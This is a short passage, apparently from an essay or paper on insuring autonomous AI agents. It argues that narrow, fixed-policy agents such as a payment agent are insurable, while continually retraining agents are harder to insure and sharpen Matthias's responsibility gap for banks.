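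They also restrict their method to agents with a narrow role, fixed permissions and a history of comparable runs. The payment agent would qualify while its policy was frozen, since it does one job and has few possible actions. An agent that kept exploring and retraining would be much harder to insure, because its past runs would be less useful for predicting its next one. Such agents are also the hardest cases for Matthias's responsibility gap, so a bank that deployed one might struggle both to blame anyone for a loss and to insure against it.
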